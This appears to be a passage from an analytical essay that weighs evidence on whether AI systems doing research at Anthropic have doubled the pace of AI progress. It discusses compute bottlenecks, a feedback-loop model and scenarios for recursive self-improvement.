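Anthropic's own figures support this. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The median answer in its March poll of 130 research staff matches the fourfold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues used. In April, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the models of 2025. In a September post on measuring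 the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It based this estimate on ratings by its own models.

Anthropic has been slower to say that the pace has doubled. In August it said in the public version of a document that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather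 than what it had observed.

The main rival explanation is a change in training methods. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that now covers METR's report, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 looks much the same, so it could be the same improvement arriving a year later. The wider record fits this fairly well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, and METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR accepts part of the argument for late 2025, but its reasons for crediting AI with most of the present speed are redacted, so readers can't tell from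 the public evidence how much of the doubling came from each cause.

Experimental compute may also explain some of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute, but a laboratory whose researchers suddenly became faster would also want more chips for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grew equally beyond their old trends, 45% of the extra effort would come from compute, and METR's estimate of AI's share would fall from 80% to 44%. Anthropic might still have bought those chips because AI had made its researchers faster, but that feedback loop would stop if the company couldn't buy more chips.

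### Why a faster pace does not prove that the loop can sustain itself

Anthropic's compute grew throughout the year METR examined, so a self-improvement loop could have doubled the pace of progress even if it was far too weak to sustain itself on fixed compute.

Suppose growth in chips and staff would by itself improve algorithms at a rate g. Better algorithms make better AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. If each 1% gained this way eventually brings another G%, where G is r × η, the total rate is

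g × (1 + G + G² + …) = g / (1 − G)

When G is one half, algorithms improve twice as fast as they would without the loop, but acceleration can sustain itself only if G is above 1. Cotra argues that because training compute stayed on its old path, software progress must have sped up 2- to 3-fold for overall capabilities to advance twice as fast. That software speedup would require a G between one half and two-thirds.

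If the numbers of chips and staff were frozen, progress would slow down even though AI was still doing most of the research. Suppose G is one half, λ and r are 1, and algorithms are improving ninefold a year, up from threefold without the loop. The first doubling after the freeze would take four and a half months, and the fourth would take nearly thirteen.

The same formula extends the time-horizon model to include AIs that do useful research. As long as G stays below 1 and staff growth slows along with compute growth, algorithmic progress remains proportional to compute growth, but with a larger multiplier. If an economy stopped increasing its spending on chips, AI progress would still slow by the same factor, but from a faster starting pace.

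Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that METR's finding of a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest views about bottlenecks, in which additional researchers achieve almost nothing without additional chips. He thinks bottlenecks that appear later are still plausible and were always the more plausible kind. The CES function shows how little the evidence distinguishes between these later bottlenecks. The table assumes that compute and labour have equal weight, that compute for experiments stayed on its previous trend, and that extra labour made research 2.5 times as fast.

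| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labour gain needed | Greatest speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | 2 times |
| 0.7 | about 11 times | 5–6 times |
| 0.83 | about 8 times | 32 times |
| 1 | about 6 times | no limit |

Anthropic's staff report a gain of about 12 times, which fits a σ of 0.7, but their impressions are far too rough to show which of the last three rows is right. If σ is 0.7, research would already be nearing its maximum speed, whereas if σ is 1, it could still speed up a great deal. If Anthropic also bought extra chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, even the first row might be possible.

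The gains could also come from the parts of research that are easiest to automate. Cunningham and colleagues describe a growth spurt, in which AI quickly improves one part of model training until another part limits further progress. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where such gains should appear first.

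Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the speed-up itself will keep growing. Two slopes, one before October 2025 and one after, aren't enough to tell whether it is growing or has settled at a new level. Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on fixed compute, which seems reasonable. He expects automation to make progress two to three times faster even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

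Better evidence would come from a laboratory whose compute stopped growing for six months or more while its AI researchers kept improving. If the laboratory kept progressing at the same pace, the case that compute is a bottleneck would weaken considerably. Without such a pause, forecasters can watch whether progress keeps speeding up while compute grows at a constant rate, and whether each gain requires more research spending than the last.

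### Four combinations

In the table, compute "binds" if AI research cannot keep accelerating without more chips. The delay figures come from the time-horizon model and are based on steady chip prices.

| Case | Expected path | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Compute binds, and spending nears a tenth of GDP | Progress stays fast for perhaps two to six more years, two to three times faster still if AI automates research, then slows as spending levels off. Later milestones arrive roughly four to seven years sooner than if spending had stopped rising at today's share. | AI revenue keeps tripling each year and lenders accept it as security. Chipmakers order several times as many factories by about 2028. Laboratories with more chips pull ahead of equally skilled rivals. |
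| Compute binds, and spending levels off well below a tenth | Doubling times for time horizons become about three times longer. The leading laboratories postpone this for a year or two by taking chips from other users. | Growth in chip purchases falls towards 1.4-fold a year. Gaps between major releases lengthen, first at companies short of chips. Automated researchers wait in line to run experiments. |
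| Compute does not bind, and spending nears a tenth of GDP | Software accelerates first, within months of full automation. New data centres then add to a process already under way, and AI spreads quickly through the economy. | Capabilities speed up quarter after quarter with no faster growth in compute. Methods found in small experiments work in the largest models. GDP growth rises clearly above 5%. |
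| Compute does not bind, and spending levels off well below a tenth | Laboratories accelerate on the chips they have, with little to see in GDP at first. Cancelled data centres and cautious lenders delay the start more than they slow what follows. | Progress keeps speeding up at a laboratory whose stock of chips is flat. Algorithms improve quickly at small scale. Revenue and investment lag far behind capabilities. |
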